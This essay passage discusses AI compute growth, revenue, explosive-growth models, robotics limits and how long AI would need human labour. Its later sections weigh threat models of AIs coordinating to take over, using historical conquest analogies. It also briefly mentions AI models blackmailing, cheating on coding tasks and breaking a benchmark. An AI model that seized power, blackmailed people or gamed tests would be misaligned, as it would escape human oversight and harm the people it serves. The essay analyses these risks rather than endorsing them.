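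A rough update suggests that he was right about this. If Nvidia's 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives for all AI chips, the world now has more than 40 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that share still holds, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue of about $130 billion comes to $10,000 to $15,000 per H100 equivalent.

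Revenue per chip may not show how productive AI is. A $30,000 chip that lasts three years costs $10,000 a year. If AI companies compete on price, revenue per chip should stay near that cost however useful the models become, and customers will keep most of the benefit. A long chip shortage would weaken this argument, because sellers could charge more. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

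### Late automation, then explosive growth

Besiroglu used the same comparison between a chip and a brain to argue that growth will eventually be explosive. In the interview with Patel, he imagined an H100 running software as capable as a human brain. The chip would cost about $30,000 and could do work that earns a person in the US $50,000 to $100,000 a year. It would therefore earn back its price within a year, and its owner could buy another. He concluded that the economy might double about once a year.

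This calculation describes what happens once the software exists, so it is consistent with the late dates. In 2025 an H100 earned about $10,000 a year, and the gap between that and $50,000 or more is one sign of how much work AI still couldn't do. The calculation assumes wages and chip prices stay the same as the number of chips grows. If competition from AI pushed the pay for this work down to $10,000 a year, the chip would take three years to repay its cost. If everyone wanted more chips at once, their price would rise until manufacturers built more factories.

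The founders expect bottlenecks to stop a software-only singularity but not explosive growth, which might seem selective. They answer that broad automation would increase chips, labor, data and machines together. Economists often object that the slowest-growing industries would hold back the rest. Erdil accepts that this can happen, but asks how large those industries are and how badly a shortage in them would limit everything else. People who lost jobs to AI could also move into work it couldn't yet do. If AI automated remote work first, software engineers might become well-paid physical workers.

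Besiroglu said that economists who raise this objection rarely say what growth rate it implies. His own estimate is specific enough to check, but it is that precise because it leaves these limits out. Erdil thought regulation was the strongest objection. He said it wouldn't be unreasonable to give a 10 to 20% chance that countries would coordinate well enough to prevent explosive growth.

Epoch's GATE model uses equations to describe how computing power, investment and automation affect one another. Each tenfold increase in computing power lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. This raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more chips, which automate more tasks. The rest is fairly standard growth economics, and the model can produce growth of 30% a year. Epoch warns that GATE's predictions are likely to be poor once automation is nearly complete. In the model,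 the main value of training is to automate more human tasks, so spending on training falls to zero once none are left, even though AI might still learn to do valuable things that no person can. GATE also relies on an assumption about how much automation each increase in computing power brings, which Erdil's two calculations try to estimate.

### How fast can the buildout continue?

AI companies' current spending makes Erdil's $10 trillion a year easier to imagine. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year, and that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continues and each dollar keeps buying 49% more computing power each year, spending would have to grow about 1.7-fold a year. It would reach $10 trillion in about four and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

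The same arithmetic also supports Erdil's view, because a few more years of growth at this rate after 2031 would cost more than the world economy could plausibly pay, unless AI had already made the economy much larger. Epoch thinks even speeding up the present buildout would require dramatic economic changes. Growth has already slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023, although it has not slowed further since.

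Physical shortages could slow the growth in AI computing power sooner. In April 2025 Patel put AI's share of the most advanced chip production at about 5%, so manufacturers could shift a lot of capacity from phones to AI. They can't do the same with high-bandwidth memory or the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor, because four AI chip designers already used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Further growth therefore depends on new factories.

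Power is another limit. According to Asianet Newsable, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* (2026) lists grid-connection delays and shortages of power equipment among the obstacles to data-center growth. A one-gigawatt data center, which uses as much power as roughly a million US homes, takes about two years to build. These delays are short compared with Erdil's 20 years, but they matter a lot to anyone who expects full automation in 2027 or 2028.

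The chips already on the way could do a great deal of work if the software were good enough. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated how many chips could be equipped with the memory that suppliers should ship from 2025 through 2027, and how many AI agents each chip could run at once. Running day and night, agents based on the best models could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figure is about 8 billion. By comparison, the US has about 100 million knowledge workers.

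These figures count hours of work, not its value, and some of the chips will reach data centers late. Even so, the figures make it unlikely that it will take until 2045 to have enough computing power to replace remote workers. The brain comparison leaves out memory, which often limits how many agents a chip can run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If full automation takes another 20 years, it will more likely be because AI still can't do some of the work.

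### What would change Besiroglu's mind?

Besiroglu's revenue test, $500 billion a year for OpenAI, is a high bar because large sales alone don't show that a product will transform the economy. In the interview with Patel, Erdil pointed out that people spend trillions of dollars on oil.

OpenAI is about a tenth of the way there. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. Anthropic has overtaken it, with annualized revenue of $81 billion according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (2026).

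The combined revenue of the leading labs could pass $500 billion in the summer of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year. Li and Bye calculate that at that rate it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of the year. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn is a reason to doubt that growth will continue at this pace, and Anthropic has warned investors that its growth may slow sharply. If the labs did reach $1 trillion on schedule, it would be hard to keep expecting a slowdown like the one after the dot-com boom.

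Besiroglu's other test was whether an AI could download and finish any new video game. The game would have to come out after the model's training data ended, and there could be no tutorials or earlier versions for the model to learn from. These conditions rule out Pokémon Red. The test shows whether a model can see, plan and learn over many hours in an unfamiliar place, as a new employee has to.

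Results from other games don't settle this. GPT-6 Astra found what Stewart calls a creative way to break Epoch AI's board game benchmark, but a board game tests little of the seeing and reacting that most video games require. Tests on ordinary work may be a better guide to remote jobs. In November 2026 Epoch gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work, and it reports that none met the standard it expects of employees.

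## Why would robots and factories take longer, and how long would AI need people?

AI that could do every job on a computer would still need people to lay cables, repair machines and build factories. Erdil and Besiroglu expect this physical work to take longer to automate than computer work, partly because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that some skills that are easy for people, such as handling objects, are hard for machines. When Patel said that the models of 2025 seemed almost there, Erdil replied that he couldn't ask Claude to pick up a cup.

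Robots also have much less data to learn from. Language models learned from text that people had put on the internet over about 30 years, but nobody has a comparable record of hand movements. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* adds that practice is harder for robots. A language model can easily try a math problem thousands of times, while a robot has to make each attempt with real objects and may break them. Google once ran an "arm farm" where robots practiced around the clock, but closed it. Companies now often have people steer robots by remote control and train a model on the recordings. They can also use simulations, but realistic ones are hard to build for delicate work.

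### Shenzhen in the desert

Patel suggested that a sufficiently intelligent AI could take a shortcut by building its own Shenzhen, the Chinese manufacturing city, in an empty desert. The city would be full of robot factories that build more robot factories, and the AI could add laboratories for any experiments it needed. The desert's economy might grow by 10,000% a year while economies elsewhere carried on as before.

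Erdil found this much more plausible than a software-only singularity, because hardware and data would grow along with software. But he thought one city was too small, because chipmaking uses materials and equipment from all over the world. Expanding that network is hard even without having to rebuild it in one place.

Erdil thought a self-sustaining build-out could be much smaller than the world economy, and that the US alone would be enough for explosive growth. But he thought the most efficient build-out would be far broader, because AI companies could buy from existing suppliers and learn from customers. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes asks users which of two answers is better, and Erdil expects AI in many workplaces to produce useful data in a similar way.

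He suspects that people imagine isolated robot cities because they expect regulation to block anything broader. He thinks they are generalizing from housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, where countries gave up much less by regulating heavily than they would here. He expects some countries to be more permissive than others and to grow faster. The smallest workable build-out therefore matters, even if nobody would choose it, because it determines how few governments would have to allow it.

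### What would people do in the meantime?

Erdil expects wages to rise at first. AI would take over part of a person's job, and the person would earn more for doing the rest. If AI then automated all remote work before robots were ready, software engineers who moved into physical jobs would earn good money because that work would be scarce relative to everything else. Output would also keep growing as more people did the physical work that limited it.

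He expects machines to push wages down eventually. He thinks that by then people would own enormous amounts of capital, and even those who owned none would be better off than today. Besiroglu pointed out that many Americans already own homes or retirement accounts, which would gain value.

Moving people into physical work would help only for a while. People who could work from home earn 46% of US wages. If they all switched to physical work and were worth as much there, the supply of physical labor, measured by pay, would rise by about 85%. That estimate is generous, since a programmer who became an electrician would be less productive at first. An economy growing at 30% a year grows by 85% in a little over two years, so explosive growth would soon need robots. Existing physical workers might not get a raise, because the newcomers would compete with them.

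### What could robots do in 2026?

In *Where Autonomy Works*, an evaluation for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded 14 tasks by how close robots were to doing them commercially without human control.

| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In commercial use | picking warehouse items; underwater inspection | warehouse robots succeed over 99% of the time, according to roboticists |
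| Limited real-world use | carrying a person through a building; delivering food | wheeled robots deliver meals at about 7 km/h in small areas |
| Works in the lab | sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | a humanoid sorted packages for an hour with about 95% accuracy, four times slower than a worker |
| Serious limits in the lab | connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | one robot watered plants but spilled water on leaves and the floor |
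| Early research | assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals | a robot positioned planks while a person did all the screwing |

Robots did best where people could arrange the surroundings for them or where small errors didn't matter. A robot can be 10 centimeters off when crossing a room, but not when grasping a glass. Even commercial robots needed some help from people. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows items, calls a person when it can't handle something. An employee has to bring Boston Dynamics' Stretch to the container it will unload.

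Rivière and Denain found that the main bottleneck was transfer, a robot's ability to handle new objects and places without much retraining. DYNA Robotics' machines folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% were good enough. But towels are much alike, and Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, which matters less if they can work 20 hours a day.

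Household tasks remain difficult for robots. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports an 88% failure rate from Stanford's AI Index. But robots are learning individual tasks quickly. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* had chosen tasks, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter, that he thought would require a sense of touch. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots did them using only cameras and simple grippers. Most of the tasks took under nine hours of new training data, according to Rivière and Denain, but the robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average.

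### Are better bodies needed, or better minds?

Inference Magazine doubts that superintelligent software would be enough to automate all work. An average man can grip and lift 40 kilograms or more with both hands, while one of the most advanced robot hands can carry 4. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one Unitree robot hand has 94 sensors. ARIA, a British research agency, is funding artificial skins and muscles that might narrow these gaps. AI could suggest designs for them, but researchers would still have to make each material and test whether it survived a month of hard use.

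Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robot bodies are already good enough for most of the work that matters. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through them. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. In Binder's view, machines lacked a mind able to control them. Robots also don't need hands to use many tools, because engineers can mount a drill or welding torch directly on an arm.

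These positions are largely compatible. Inference Magazine considers what it would take to automate every human task, while Binder considers only the tasks needed to build more machines. The economy Binder describes can grow without robot babysitters or lawyers, but it needs cabling, and robots are still seriously limited at connecting cables in tight spaces.

Anthropic has tested part of Binder's claim by having general-purpose models supervise software trained to move robot arms. Supervision still made the arms perform somewhat worse overall. But the best models reduced performance far less than earlier ones did, and they helped with tasks the arm software couldn't do alone.

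Binder's argument also creates a problem for Erdil's order of events. Some people already operate machines remotely for a living, so AI that could do all remote work could presumably operate robots too. If so, programmers would work on building sites only until manufacturers had made enough robots.

### How fast could machines build more machines?

An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once AI and robots can build more robots, chips and factories. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labor costing $30 an hour would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. A robot that worked at a fifth of a person's speed would take about 30 weeks, which would still make it an excellent investment if it worked reliably.

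Binder estimates growth for a whole economy using input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Steelmaking needs ore, coal and electricity, for example, and a new factory needs steel, concrete and machinery. Other data show how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out. Binder can then calculate the fastest rate at which the economy could reproduce itself if robots and chips replaced workers.

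In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the longer series behind the essay, one version of this calculation gives a growth rate $g$ of 0.788 a year. The doubling time is then

$$T=\frac{\ln 2}{g}=\frac{0.693}{0.788}\approx0.88\ \text{years}$$

or between 10 and 11 months. The calculation assumes full automation and no other new technology. Less favorable assumptions slow growth without stopping it.

| Assumption | Time for output to double |
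|---|---|
| All output goes into growth | about a year |
| The same, with delays for construction | well under two years |
| Half of output goes to consumption | about 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear power replace fossil fuels | closer to two years than one |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much, and factories run at today's rates | just over two years |
| Starting from today's economy | several years for the first doubling |

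The last row matters most for how long AI would need people. Today's economy makes a lot of consumer goods but few robots, and the machine tools needed to make more robots are scarce. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. During the boom, factories might hire more people.

Even these growth rates would be far higher than any in history. In *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an engineer replying to Erdil notes that South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13% a year at its peak. The engineer thinks cheap AI labor could beat this record because skilled work accounts for much of the cost of complex equipment. For example, an MRI scanner costs over $1 million largely because specialists make its parts in small numbers.

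Supply chains are the weakest part of Binder's case. A reader of the series objected that factories for advanced chips are extremely complex and slow to expand, so they might hold everything else back. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment needed and that heavier investment can make up for long delays. But Binder had not studied the problem in detail, and an industry can look well supplied on average and still lack one essential machine, such as the lithography equipment that prints the most advanced chips. Erdil's objection to Shenzhen in the desert is similar.

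Binder and Erdil mostly agree about what happens after full automation. Their main disagreement is over how soon AI that can do all remote work could also do physical work.

### When would AI have more physical power than people?

Patel relayed a question from Kokotajlo to the founders about when AIs, with their robots, would have more physical power than people. Kokotajlo worries less about exotic inventions than about whether humans stay in control.

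Erdil replied that there would be no separate "AI economy" to compare with the human one. He thought this idea came from expecting a software-only singularity. Besiroglu said that AIs would do better to use existing markets and supply chains than to "set up shop on some island somewhere".

Patel answered that conquerors have also joined existing economies. The Spanish relied on local labor to mine silver in the Americas. The East India Company began by trading in India, employed relatively few British people there, and still took over.

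Erdil conceded that AIs would eventually do most of the economy's work and that, if they somehow coordinated to take over, they could probably do it. But he doubted they would want to. He said the US could easily invade Guatemala but doesn't because it would gain little. AIs that already received almost all the income would likewise gain little by taking the rest, and doing so would damage the rules that let everyone cooperate. Besiroglu added that wars usually need more than conflicting goals, such as one side misjudging the other's strength. Otherwise both sides do better by negotiating.

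Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, asked in *You Better Mechanize* (2025) why AIs wouldn't take the rest anyway, or why they would preserve the public goods people need to survive. He also doubted that people could live off their capital for long, because property rights have never been secure over long periods.

Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. AIs may gain little by taking people's remaining property, but they would also lose less by taking it as people became less useful and less able to resist. AIs might still respect human property to protect their own, though Britain and Spain had property laws at home while they took land abroad. A negotiated settlement might not help people much either. Patel observed that China's settlement with Britain after the Opium Wars may have been better than more fighting, but was worse than never having met the British.

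Erdil also questioned whether AIs would act as a group, since young people, for example, don't band together to take over the economy. Patel replied with Kokotajlo's example of Hernán Cortés, who had to fight off a Spanish force sent to arrest him and still conquered Mexico, so rivalry among the Spanish did not protect the people there. AIs that are copies of one another might also find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people.

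Erdil was optimistic mainly because the AIs of 2025 showed no sign of wanting to take over. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) defend this view in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superintelligent AI would have alien goals and kill everyone. The founders say the book's examples of bad behavior, such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, are rare and look human rather than alien. They also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution, because evolution can shape a brain only through the genome, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They therefore expect AI to turn out much closer to what its developers intended.

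The founders also expect developers to make AI safer by releasing it, finding problems and fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail once AI is powerful enough to defeat humanity, because developers won't get a second try. The founders reply that there will first be a long period when AI is like Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world.

Human-like motives in AI would be limited comfort, since Cortés had human motives and still conquered the Aztecs. The argument about a middle period is better, and physical bottlenecks would strengthen it, although the founders don't use them here. If AI needed years to acquire robots and factories, people would have longer to notice problems, though they would still have to recognize them and be willing to act.

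### Would being needed keep people in control?

The bottlenecks give good reason to think AI would need people to run the economy for some time. None of the three founders seems to have given a specific date for the end of human labor. Erdil's 2045 date refers to remote work, and the secondhand range of 10 to 30 years doesn't separate physical work from desk work.

Binder expects robot production to rise from near zero to tens of millions a year within a few years of AI that can do all human cognitive work. Twenty million robots running around the clock would work as many hours as about 88 million full-time employees. If they were three to ten times slower than people, as robots were in early 2026, they would replace only about 9 to 29 million. People would therefore still be needed for at least several years after such AI arrived, and for longer if robots stayed slow or unreliable. On Erdil's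 forecast, people would be needed until around 2050 or later, but if AI automated all white-collar work by 2028, they might be needed only until the early or mid-2030s.

While AI still needed people, they would have some power to refuse to cooperate, but only if enough of them refused together. The East India Company ruled Indian workers even though it depended on them. In Erdil's account, high wages would give individual workers a reason to keep working. Countries would also be tempted to continue. Binder argues in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* that competition makes restraint unstable, because whoever builds faster gets ahead.

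The bottlenecks are much weaker evidence that people would keep control. AI could make most of the important decisions while people still repaired its power lines. Besiroglu expects AI to gradually determine more of what happens in the world, and thinks this could make people much richer.

Most people could also lose power to other people. Binder points out that governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. Rulers who rely on oil revenue can often ignore their people, and a government with an automated economy and army could ignore them too.
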